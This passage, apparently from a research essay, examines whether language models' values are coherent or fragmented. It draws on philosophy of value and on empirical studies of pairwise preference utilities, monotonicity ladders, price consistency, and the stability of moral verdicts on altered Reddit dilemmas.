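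That pattern could also be principled. The model might think dismissal is worse when other people depend on the salary. If so, it should object just as strongly when the employee supports an elderly parent, and less strongly when the children are grown up and rich. diSessa and colleagues make a similar point about physics, where technical ideas usually come with explicit conditions for their use, while intuitive ideas may have limits that nothing explains. A model's values can depend on context and still be coherent if its other commitments explain why the limits fall where they do.

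A set of values can also be fragmented even when each fragment is coherent. Egan discusses the philosopher David Lewis's admission that he once believed that the railway in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true. Egan imagines Lewis pointing one way when someone on Nassau Street asks him where north is, and along the tracks when someone asks him on the train. Lewis acts on one consistent map in the street and another on the train, and never on all three beliefs at once, so Egan compares his beliefs to an atlas from which he takes different maps at different times.

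A model could have an atlas of values, with different maps for different contexts. It might guard privacy strictly whenever its instructions describe it as a legal assistant, and use personal data freely whenever they describe it as a marketing assistant. Averaging its answers would suggest a moderate concern for privacy that it shows in neither role. Egan, following the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, warns that if a researcher can add a new map for every awkward answer, the account explains nothing because it fits any behaviour. Each map needs to cover many answers, and the researcher should say in advance when the model will use it.

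Coherence may also appear only because someone asked for it. Leiser reports an interview with a person who said that going out in cold weather causes colds and denied that germs do. When pressed for the mechanism, the person suddenly suggested that germs get in because the body is busy warming itself. Asked whether this was a long-held view, the person admitted to never having thought about the whole process. Leiser argues that no process in long-term memory finds and reconciles conflicting beliefs. People do this only when both beliefs are in working memory, which holds very little.

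The mechanism in a language model is different, but the same mistake is possible. When a tester asks for a principle and then for verdicts in one conversation, the answers may agree only because they were given in the same conversation. Asking for them in separate conversations is a better test of whether they already agreed.

### When values themselves conflict

Incoherent answers might also be correct if truths about value do not fit together. Queloz (2025) argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth* that they may not. He is responding to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has spoken of a "relatively simple web of truth" that could help models overcome gaps and errors in their training data.

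Queloz calls truths systematic when they are free of contradiction and also support one another, so that some can be inferred from others. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a noughts-and-crosses grid with a single cross in it. Suppose someone knows that the cross is not in the top or bottom row, and not in the right-hand square of the middle row. She can work out that it is not in the right-hand column, even if nobody told her. His argument about values then runs roughly as follows:

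1. Where truths are systematic, a model can in principle use some of them to recover others that its training data omit or get wrong.
2. There are many distinct values, and they do not reduce to a single one such as happiness.
3. Some of these values conflict by their nature, so nobody can fully honour them all.
4. Conflicting values often have no common unit of measurement and no fixed order of priority.
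5. Truths about such values need not form a consistent and connected whole.
6. Models therefore cannot rely on such a whole to get beyond their training data on moral questions, as they can on geography.

Queloz also thinks that when values conflict, the person who must act should be the one to judge which matters more in the situation. This is a reason not to hand our decisions over to models, but it doesn't settle how a model's own values are organised.

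Queloz's best support for the fifth step is a contrast between two kinds of conflict. If someone finds that two of her beliefs about geography conflict, she concludes that at least one is wrong. If she finds that she owes a friend both truth and comfort but can't give both, she may have made no mistake. Whichever she chooses, the other obligation still gives her cause for regret or a reason to make amends. Queloz therefore warns that removing conflicts from a set of moral requirements can distort what a model is supposed to learn.

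But values can conflict without any contradiction between moral truths. "Honesty counts in favour of telling him" and "kindness counts against telling him" can both be true, just as a house can be well built and badly placed. Some pluralists also say that a person can have two obligations that she can't fulfil together, and that both can stand even after she has weighed everything. These obligations contradict each other only if we also assume that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that nobody ought to do the impossible. A pluralist can reject either assumption and keep a consistent set of moral truths.

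The truths can also support one another even when the values share no common unit. Queloz accepts that people can compare values they cannot measure on one scale, and can have reasons for their verdicts. If honesty outweighs kindness when a comforting lie would make a friend lose his savings, it should also outweigh kindness when the same lie would make him lose his savings and his house. This property, called monotonicity, lets a model infer a verdict that nobody taught it. Philosophers known as particularists would object that a consideration can change its force from one case to another. But they would still have to identify something in the new case that changes it, and swapping the order of two answers on a screen would not count.

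Queloz calls the truth about values "largely asystematic" in summarising his argument, but later says that such truths are "at least partly" so. The stronger claim is doubtful if conflicting values can still support many inferences. The weaker claim is plausible, and it gives a reason to expect fewer reliable inferences in ethics than in geography. We can't infer from it how many fewer, or how systematic any particular model's values are. They could be more systematic than the moral truth or much less so.

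Pluralism does make forced choices harder to interpret. Queloz follows the philosopher Ruth Chang in holding that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Careers in philosophy and consulting may be an example. A slightly higher consulting salary need not make consulting the better option. Someone who must keep choosing might pick each career half the time, both before and after the raise, while always preferring the better-paid consulting job to the worse-paid one. These choices would puzzle a tester who assumed that every option had a single score, because the tester would expect the raise to make people choose consulting more often.

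A pluralist model's judgments should vary mostly where important values conflict. A fragmented model's judgments would also reverse between cases where each value still favors the same option. Expressions of regret are weak evidence of pluralism, because a model has read many of them and can easily produce its own. It would be stronger evidence if the model chose an option that avoided sacrificing one value for another when such an option became available.

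### Where the comparison with students fails

Researchers on students' ideas of force could use Newton's laws to judge whether two situations were alike, and so whether a student had split one kind of case into two. Researchers on values have no such standard. diSessa and colleagues warn that even Newton's laws are not a neutral standard. Some preschoolers thought that the colour of a block affected the forces on it, so situations that looked identical to the researchers were different to the children. Everyday thinking also groups things that physics separates, such as a balanced pair of scales and a person's balanced karma. diSessa and colleagues conclude that each way of thinking divides situations that the other treats as alike.

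Ethics has no agreed standard for judging whether a model's values are consistent. Suppose a model approves of pulling a lever that kills one person to save five, but condemns pushing one person to his death to save five. A strict utilitarian would call this inconsistent, because he sees no important difference between the two cases. Someone who thinks it wrong to use a person as a tool would call it a sound distinction.

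Testers can partly avoid this problem by changing details that are irrelevant under any moral theory, such as the labels on the options. These changes can expose a shallow trigger, but they reveal little about how a model's deeper commitments connect. Testers can also judge a model by the principles it states, but only if those principles, unlike "balance everyone's interests", are specific enough to rule something out.

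The children in the force studies had not learned Newton's theory, so they could not recite it and then fall back on their own ideas. A language model, by contrast, can summarise Kant, apply his principles to a case, and argue the other side when asked. Its training text probably includes the famous dilemmas and many discussions of how to answer them. A verdict that fits a theory may therefore come from applying the theory or from repeating what people usually say about that case. Verdicts on new cases are better evidence, and so are verdicts the model gives when nobody has mentioned a theory.

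Girani's master's thesis in physics, *Large Language Models and Knowledge in Pieces as Epistemological Laboratories* (2026), compares language models with diSessa's account of students. The comparison is conceptual, with no new experiments. Girani likens noticing, by which a person picks out the relevant aspects of a situation, to attention, the calculation by which a model weighs the tokens in its text. He argues that in both students and models, many small elements can produce orderly results without an overall theory to organise them.

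This is a useful warning against inferring unified values from fluent, consistent answers. It is weaker as an argument that models' values are fragmented, because a system with small parts can still follow a general rule. Tokens are also much too small to correspond to moral triggers. A trigger such as "the user seems frightened" would depend on many tokens at once, so a researcher would have to look for it in the patterns the network computes from them.

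Girani also reports Vosniadou's objection that some of the fragmentation in such studies may come from questions that break up a student's otherwise consistent answers. A test made of hundreds of disconnected moral choices could have the same effect on a model. Leiser's interviews suggest the opposite problem, that persistent questioning can lead people to form a theory on the spot. It would make sense to use both kinds of test and see whether the results agree.

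The difference Girani stresses most is experience. People build p-prims from pushing, lifting and watching things fall, whereas a language model learns about these things from data. This makes it risky to assume that a model's values have the same triggers as ours. A person may recoil from cruelty partly because she knows what pain feels like, but a model may have learned to condemn it from which words tend to appear together. The model could then miss cruelty described in unusual terms.

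Quintin Pope and Alex Turner have proposed another way separate values could form. CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was working, summarised the idea in a short notice, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). On this theory, human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, which form when the brain rewards something. For instance, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough of these episodes, the person has a friendship shard that affects decisions in similar situations.

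Shard theory resembles knowledge in pieces, but Pope and Turner proposed it for human brains, and it may not carry over to language models. Developers also train models with rewards, but a model gets much of what it knows about morality from predicting text, before any developer rewards its answers. The danger Egan describes applies here too, because one can divide almost any behaviour into pieces and call each piece a shard. Even finding shards in a model wouldn't settle the dispute, since a shard that applied almost everywhere and was closely connected to the others would look much like a commitment on the coherence account. To support fragmentation, a researcher would have to show that each shard applies in a narrow range of situations and that changing one leaves most of the others as they were.

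## Whether pairwise choices reveal one set of preferences

The main evidence for the coherence account comes from forced choices between pairs of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models such choices and concluded that the larger ones had coherent preferences.

The researchers used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. Some were about the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid striking the Earth. Others were about the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Each prompt showed two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked the model to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. The researchers usually sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1, and ten more times with the outcomes in the opposite order.

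Eighteen of the models had publicly available weights, and five were proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All date from 2024 or earlier. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Testing them all would have been expensive, so a program repeatedly selected pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had rarely appeared in earlier comparisons.

### From choices to scores

Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility model, a statistical model that gives each option a score and predicts choices from the differences between scores. Their version is called Thurstonian, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, and lets the scores vary. Each time outcome x comes up, its utility is a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The option with the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then

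P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5. The variances add up to 1, whose square root is 1, so the probability is Φ(1), or about 0.84. If each variance were 2, the same difference in means would give Φ(0.5), or about 0.69.

The researchers fit the means and variances to the recorded choices. The formula allows for noise, but the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so no set of means can reproduce a cycle. A language model whose choices formed many cycles would fit badly, so the researchers treat a good fit as evidence of coherence.

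The larger models' preferences among three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips. The fitted utilities were also better for larger models at predicting choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the left-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

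### Lotteries, means and ends

A ranking shows which outcomes a model prefers, but not by how much. Mazeika and colleagues tested the spacing with lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. An agent has the expected-utility property if its utility for a lottery equals the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

U(L) = Σ p(o) U(o).

If $100 has a utility of 2 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, a lottery with an even chance of each should have a utility of 1. Ranking the lottery between the two doesn't guarantee this, since a very cautious model could value it only slightly more than getting nothing.

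The gap between the expected and the measured utility shrank as models became more capable, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The same trend appeared when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election came close to a weighted average of the utilities of particular candidates winning. This is better evidence of connected preferences than the lack of cycles, because it relates choices about a lottery to separate choices about its prizes. But a cruder process could partly produce this result, since a description that mixes good and bad news will tend to get a middling score.

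The researchers also tested whether models value some things as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible results. If a model values hard work partly as a route to promotion, its utility for working hard should depend on its utility for being promoted and on how likely the work is to succeed. More capable models fitted this pattern better. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted absurd probabilities, in which working hard made promotion less likely. Twenty scenarios are not many, but this test comes closer than a ranking does to testing how a model's values relate to one another.

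Another experiment used linear probes, simple formulas that estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity while it processes that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. These models therefore seem to compute something like a score for each outcome without comparing it to an alternative. But a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use to choose, so the result doesn't establish that the score influences the choice.

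The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each stayed similar when the researchers translated the prompts into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put long stretches of software code first. This is some evidence that the models' preferences don't depend on shallow triggers. But a high correlation between utilities from different prompts is easy to get when the outcomes range from a kayak to an asteroid impact, and it could hide many changes among outcomes of similar value.

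### When the order of the options decides

These results depend partly on how Mazeika and colleagues handle answers that follow the order of the options. Models sometimes answer A whichever outcome is listed first. The researchers average over both orders, so a model that always answers A counts as choosing each outcome half the time, and the utility model treats it as indifferent between them.

They defend this with the example of GPT-4o, which answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. It seems to have defaulted to A when the options were close in value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to default to B in the same way. Averaging over both orders also improved predictions of held-out choices for many models.

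*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports part of this. In choices between options that differed in average payoff and risk, position mattered mostly when the options were close in utility. But an ordinary position bias would produce the same pattern. If coming first adds a fixed bonus to an option's score, the bonus will change the choice only when the gap between the options is smaller than the bonus. Position would then matter in close cases even if the model weren't using it to express indifference.

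If the bonus is small, it hardly matters which explanation is right, because a model with one stable ranking and a slight lean towards the first option is still largely coherent. A large bonus is more serious, because averaging then records a tie for every preference too weak to overcome it. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), models chose between hotel rooms. Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first option, so averaging would make it look indifferent between all the rooms. Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards the first option, and GPT-4o showed little or no bias.

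*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) instead treats an answer that changes with the order of the options as a violation of completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options. Its prompts let a model with no preference answer "Indifferent". Mazeika's models couldn't give that answer, so it is more reasonable to read their repeated A's as indifference.

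Forcing a choice can also make a slight preference look like a strong one. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a similar comparison of countries with answers on a scale. Removing the scale's neutral midpoint made scores less uniform across countries and produced a ranking.

The calculation behind the ten-to-one figure can also magnify a slight preference. Mazeika and colleagues fit the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country. If a is the same for both countries, one Japanese life equals e^(Δb/a) American lives, where Δb is Japan's b minus America's. To take invented values, if Δb is 0.69 and a is 0.3, the exchange rate is about ten to one. If a is 1, the same Δb gives a rate of only about two to one. Valuing lives at ten to one would still be bad,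 but the rate could come from a slight preference for one nationality in a model that responds weakly to the number of lives, rather than from a strong preference.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Ajayi and colleagues object more generally, drawing on the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, that representations of this kind are easy to obtain. Any complete and transitive set of choices over a fixed list can be represented by a utility function, whatever produced the choices. For example, a model that always picked the longer description would have a utility function too.

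The fit was not automatic, since a model whose choices contained many cycles would not have fit. But predicting held-out choices doesn't fully answer the objection. If the researchers hold back the choice between a kayak and a horse, they can predict it from the scores they estimated for each using other pairs. They can't do the same for a canoe if it wasn't among the original options, because they have no score for it. The fitted utilities are a list of 500 numbers, which could come from a few general commitments or from 500 separate reactions that share a common scale.

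Ajayi and colleagues tested whether preferences extend to new cases by making outcomes from Mazeika's list better or worse. They chose outcomes with a property that could vary in degree, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, giving a ladder of seven rungs with the original in the middle. They discarded doubtful ladders, kept 100, and compared every rung with the same 30 rival statements. If a model prefers rung 5 to rung 4, and rung 4 to some rival, it should also prefer rung 5 to that rival.

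For each ladder and rival, the researchers recorded how often the model chose each rung. The seven win rates form a curve, which passes if it never falls:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

A curve that rises from 0.10 to 0.90 without a dip passes. Even a small drop, such as from 0.50 on the fourth rung to 0.48 on the fifth, would make it fail. A model's strict monotonicity is the percentage of its 3,000 curves that pass.

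When models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of the curves against rivals passed. The averages cover up to 16 configurations, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two. The table shows six models that the researchers tested in both settings. Its last two columns give the percentage of curves with a statistically reliable rise from the bottom of the ladder to the top.

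| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Reliable rise, reasoning off | Reliable rise, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

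A model that prefers rung 5 to rung 4, rung 4 to a rival and the rival to rung 5 has made a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues rarely found cycles in large models. The most likely reason for the difference is that neighbouring rungs are nearly equal in value, while three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 usually are not. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people's intransitive choices also cluster among options of nearly equal value.

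However, a single ranking of statements can't explain all the failures, even if some rungs are awkwardly worded. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 put the rungs in the right order every time on 70 of the 100 ladders. If a fixed score for each statement had decided all its choices, every curve from those 70 ladders would have passed, and its strict monotonicity would have been at least 70%. It was 41.3%. A fixed bonus for position wouldn't lower the figure, because it would affect every rung equally. Many of the failures must therefore depend on which rung was compared with which rival statement, or on remaining randomness in close choices.

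The fragmentation account predicts effects that depend on the pairing, since the alternative can draw attention to a different feature of the same outcome. The size of these effects is unknown. Ajayi and colleagues stress that models chose decisively, with win rates near 0 or 1, but at temperature zero even a slight preference produces such rates. Repeating the test at temperature 1 would help show whether the reversals reflect large or small changes in preference.

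### What the ladder score measures

The average of 59.5% understates how often individual steps hold, because a curve passes only if all six of its steps hold. If each step held with a probability of 0.92, independently of the others, about 61% of curves would pass (0.92⁶). Assuming independence, the scores in the table correspond to between 80% and 96% of steps holding. Real steps are probably not independent, but the calculation shows why a model can fail on many curves while getting most steps right. Ajayi and colleagues say that a coherent model would score close to 100%, but they didn't test whether people could meet this demanding standard.

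The lowest score, 10.1%, came from a base model, GLM-4.5 Base. The researchers scored it from the probabilities it gave to the letters A and B instead of counting its answers. When answers are counted, win rates of 0 or 1 produce many ties, which count as passes. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so even the smallest dip counts as a failure. This may explain part of the low score. Without the base model, the average rises to 62.8%.

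The score can also be misleadingly high, because a perfectly flat curve never falls and so passes. If the rival is "You save a child from terminal illness" and the ladder is about a slightly better or worse holiday, a model may choose the child every time. That choice is sensible, but it provides no evidence about whether the model's preferences track the quality of the holiday.

Flat curves matter most for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. It had the highest strict monotonicity, at 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves rose reliably, so at least 22.1% of its curves passed without a reliable rise. Nemotron-3-Super with reasoning off had lower strict monotonicity, at 71.9%, but 89.6% of its curves rose reliably. Nemotron would score higher than Opus on a test that required a curve to rise reliably without ever falling. At least 61.5% of Nemotron's curves must meet both conditions, because its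 two percentages add up to 161.5%, while at most 58.0% of Opus's curves can.

In case strict monotonicity seemed too harsh a test, Ajayi and colleagues also measured how closely each curve follows a steady trend. The average score was 0.93 out of 1, but a steady trend in the wrong direction also scores 1. Their prediction test is more useful. On about 95% of ladders, knowing the rung helped predict choices the researchers had held back. So the models responded to how good an outcome was, even when they did not do so at every step.

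Some steps in the ladders may have changed more than the intended property. The researchers used another model, GPT-5.5, to check for this. Of the 146 ladders it checked, 9 passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones if they passed the other checks. A stronger rung that offered a better health programme, for example, might also have implied higher taxes. A cycle would still be inconsistent, because a model that prefers the stronger rung overall should keep preferring it. But a reversal would be less surprising, since some rival options might draw attention to the taxes.

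Differences between subjects are harder to interpret. Average strict monotonicity was 38% for personal freedom, 40% for religion and 68% for life and species with reasoning off, and 39%, 43% and 89% with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, so they are least coherent about contested subjects. This is plausible, but there was only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species. United States politics, which is at least as contested and has 29 ladders, would be a better test.

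### Size and reasoning

Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence increased with model size, but Ajayi and colleagues found no such trend. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the mid-sized Mini scored higher than both the smaller Nano and the full-sized model, whether reasoning was on or off. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

Both findings could be right. Mazeika's models ranged from half a billion parameters to at least 405 billion, and the smallest may have given erratic answers because they misread the questions. Some of the improvement with size could therefore come from better reading comprehension. Once models can understand the questions, size may matter less. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports correct predictions for 93.6% of Qwen3.5-9B's held-out choices, compared with 93.4% for the much larger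 DeepSeek-V3.2.

Training methods also make the effect of size hard to isolate. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, a process called distillation. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation itself makes the smaller model more coherent. They didn't test this, and the comparison within one model family can't separate the effect of distillation from the other differences between the models.

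Reasoning had a clearer effect in the GPT-5.4 family. It raised strict monotonicity by 32.9 percentage points for Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for the full-sized model. Nano with reasoning outscored the full-sized model without it. Outside that family, Opus and Nemotron gained only 4.1 and 2.1 points, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid lost 8.8. The prompts also differed, because only the models with reasoning on were told to take their time.

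Part of the gain may come from flatter curves, since the share of curves with a reliable rise fell in all three GPT-5.4 models. Flatter curves can't explain all of Nano's gain, because at most 25.3% of its curves both rose reliably and never fell with reasoning off, and at least 35.0% did so with reasoning on. The published percentages don't show whether flatter curves explain all of the gain in the other two models. A flat curve can also result from following a general principle, since a model that reasons may write that saving lives matters more than possessions and then apply this to every rung.

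Ajayi and colleagues think that reasoning brings out preferences a model already has. They argue that if reasoning created coherence, it would help most on the least coherent subjects, but it helped least on those, such as religion and personal freedom. Among the GPT-5.4 models they compared, however, reasoning helped the least coherent one most. The same argument would then imply that reasoning does create coherence, so it can't show where the extra coherence comes from.

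Tak and colleagues also found that models were generally more consistent across their tests with reasoning enabled. They tested completeness and transitivity, along with two further conditions that an expected-utility maximiser must meet, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that a model choosing between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays $30 or $10 switch to the gamble at most once as the chance of $30 rises. Independence requires that adding the same extra possibility to both options doesn't reverse a preference.

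However, the prompts for the continuity and independence tests included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. A model could pass by following that instruction and doing the arithmetic, so passing reveals little about its own preferences. The other two tests are more informative because their prompts didn't always specify a goal. Some of the transitivity questions were moral, such as whether it is better to tell a lie that saves a life, to stay silent and let someone die, or to tell a truth that leads to a death.

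### Whether prices add up

Ford and colleagues tested whether a model's valuations agree when researchers ask for them in different ways. They described a person to the model, such as a traveller who cares most about a low fare, and asked it to judge flights, apartments or hotel rooms on that person's behalf. The test therefore measured whether a model represents someone else's preferences consistently, and a model could fail it even if its own values were coherent.

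One kind of question asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. The other showed two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change before the person no longer cared which one to take. If item x costs p and item y costs q, the answer to the second question should be

r = (U(y) − q) − (U(x) − p).

Suppose the model's answers imply that the person would pay up to $400 for a flight listed at $300, and up to $500 for another listed at $350. The first price is $100 below the person's maximum and the second is $150 below, so the second could rise by $50 before the two flights were equally good deals. If the model's direct estimate of that increase is $120, the two methods disagree by $70.

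Ford and colleagues asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 300 such questions 15 times each, in a new conversation each time. They analysed nine combinations of subject and user description separately. Their tests rejected a single utility function in all nine combinations for five of the models, and in four for the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B.

The best-fitting utility function differed from the average answers by 1.6% to 6.1% of typical prices for flights and apartments, depending on the model, and by 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The hotel questions used fewer and more extreme items, from half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night, so the larger errors don't mean that models understand hotels less well.

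Despite these errors, the models were fairly consistent about which option was better. The two methods gave reliably different amounts in 20 to 42 of the 48 comparisons, but clearly favoured opposite options in only one to six. A company could often use either method to learn which flight a customer would prefer, but could get very different estimates of how much more the customer would pay for it.

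Even answers to the same kind of question were sometimes inconsistent. In a small extra test, the researchers split the change from one apartment or flight to another into smaller steps and added up the model's valuations of those steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, the total differed from the direct answer by an average of 8.3% of the price with two steps and 36.2% with sixteen. Rounding could cause this if a model assigns a round amount to each small improvement.

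The analysis assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to a person at every price. Someone with a strict budget would violate this assumption without being inconsistent, as Ford and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't ask people the same questions, and people's stated prices are known to change with the wording. The results therefore count against treating a model's answers as measurements on one exact scale, but they don't show that models are less consistent than the customers they stand in for.

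Tak and colleagues found another mismatch when they asked models to price small objects such as a coffee mug. People usually demand more to give up a mug than they would pay to get one. The models instead set a lower minimum price as sellers than their maximum price as buyers. No single value for the mug fits both answers, and a trader who bought and sold at those prices would lose money. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to set fair prices at their own expense. If so, generosity towards the other party could explain both answers, and the models would be treating people consistently even though their valuations of the mug conflict.

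## Whether moral judgments survive changes to the scenario

Generosity and confusion can lead to the same price for a coffee mug. To tell such explanations apart, researchers can change one detail of a case and see whether the judgment changes. In moral tests, they use contrasting scenarios, which are versions of a story that differ in a known way.

Suppose a man reads his sister's diary and a model's verdict is that he was wrong. If a tester changes something irrelevant, such as the colour of the diary, the verdict should stay the same. If the tester adds something relevant, such as that the sister had talked of killing herself, the verdict should at least become milder. Both tests are needed because they detect different faults. The first wouldn't catch a model that merely reacts to the word "diary", since its verdict would stay the same after either change. The second might not catch a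 model whose answers change whenever the text does.

### Deciding which details matter

Somebody has to decide in advance which details should matter, and moral theories disagree about this. *The (Un)reliability of Moral Judgments* points out that some factors, such as the colour of a diary, seem irrelevant on a very wide range of theories. But if a verdict changes when a stranger in the story becomes a daughter, some people will call that proper loyalty and others bias.

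It can be hard to tell whether even a seemingly trivial detail is morally relevant. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva had a program remove one "non-essential" sentence from each of many stories. In a story about body image, it removed the sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight, and at least three of four models changed their verdict. But her weight could well be relevant to a dispute about her body. Treating relevant details as non-essential makes a model's values look more fragmented than they are.

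### Everyday quarrels, rewritten

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took their 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were the "asshole" in it. Four models from 2024 and 2025 chose among five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, both were, nobody was, or the story didn't give enough information.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven altered versions of each story, roughly 30,000 in all. Three versions had surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather. Six added a persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The other two, called point-of-view changes, retold the whole story without the forum's slang, once in the first person and once in the third. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the majority of three verdicts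 on the original story.

| Model | Originals on which three verdicts did not all match | Flips after surface edits | Flips after persuasive cues | Flips after point-of-view changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |

Surface edits probably had a small real effect on GPT-4.1's verdicts, and perhaps on Claude's, whereas DeepSeek's flips could all be chance. The researchers attribute the flips after surface edits largely to chance, because the average of 7.5% lies within the range of the first column of figures. But that column counts a story if its three original verdicts disagree at all, while a flip means that one new verdict differs from the majority of those three. If a model varies between two verdicts, a fourth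 answer to the unchanged story would differ from the majority only one-third to two-thirds as often as the first three disagree. For GPT-4.1, chance alone would therefore produce a flip rate of 1.3% to 2.6%, well below the 7.3% observed after surface edits.

The point-of-view changes had a much larger effect, flipping 24.3% of verdicts on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat the narrative perspective as a clue to who is to blame. However, the original posts were already in the first person, and retelling them in the first person still flipped 21.3% of verdicts. Retelling them in the third person flipped 27.3%, so most of the effect probably came from something the two retellings shared.

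The retellings all used different answer labels from the original posts. For the posts, models chose between the forum's labels, such as "You're the Asshole". For the retellings, they chose between labels for who was "at fault". A man who forgets a friend's birthday may be at fault without being an asshole, so a coherent judge could answer the two questions differently. However, the prompts defined the forum's labels in terms of fault, which should have made the two questions more similar.

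The retelling may also have changed more than the researchers intended. Two reviewers checked 100 altered texts of all kinds and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. But one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 texts and the other in 8, and their rate of agreement implies that only one text was on both lists. The 24.3% is therefore weaker evidence of fragmentation than it looks. Using the same labels for every version would show how much of the 24.3% remains.

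The researchers also kept 100 stories unaltered and changed only how they asked models to judge them. When models had to explain their reasoning first, 22.8% of verdicts changed. This could be reasonable, since a judge may change her mind while working through a case. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, where developers usually put them, changed 22.5% of verdicts. GPT-4.1, the most consistent model when prompts were repeated, changed 39% of its verdicts after this move, while Claude changed 11%.

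On the same 100 stories, models put all the blame on one side in 78.8% of cases when the instructions were in the system prompt, compared with 71.0% in the usual arrangement. The difference was probably not just random, and no moral theory makes the position of the instructions relevant. This is the experiment's best evidence of a shallow trigger, although the researchers also shortened the instructions slightly when they moved them.

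Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how the question is asked matters more than any change to the story. Their comparison exaggerates this because it underrepresents verdicts that blamed only the other party, which were by far the most stable. Those made up over half of the verdicts in the full set, but the 100 stories in the comparison were chosen so that the four main verdicts were equally common.

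Reasoning made little difference to how consistent the verdicts were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three ways of asking in 69.2% of cases with reasoning on and 67.8% with it off. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning version of V3, did so in 61.3% of cases, compared with 58.6% for V3. The large gains that reasoning brought the GPT-5.4 models on ladders of outcomes may not carry over to verdicts about quarrels.

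### Close calls

Some verdicts may flip because the case was a close call to begin with. To check this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model about 200 of the stories fifteen times and measured how much its verdicts varied, using normalised entropy:

H = −(1/log 5) Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict k. H is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. Ten answers for one verdict and five for another give about 0.40.

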